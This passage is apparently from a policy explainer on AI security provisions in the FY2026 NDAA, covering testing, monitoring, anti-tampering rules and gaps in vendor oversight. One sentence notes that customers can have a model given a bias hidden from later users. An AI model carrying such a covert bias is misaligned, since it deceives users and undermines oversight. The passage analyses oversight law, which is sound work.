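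Section 1512 ordered a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days, including standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI and protection against tampering and attacks through suppliers, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Section 6602 requires intelligence agencies to track how well their AI systems work and whether they are safe and lawful, and section 6603 calls for risk-based standards for testing those systems, as Lawfare describes. Customers, too, can ask for a model to be given a bias that later users don't know about. Section 6603 also restricts intelligence officials' power to have models altered to favour a viewpoint, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*.

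None of these provisions gives the military a general right to inspect a vendor's model or requires it to keep a second supplier. Section 1533's duty to assess systems covers only "major" ones, which must have at least 500 users a year. That threshold has little to do with danger. A tool that drafts options for 300 officers at one headquarters would fall below it, however much depended on those drafts.
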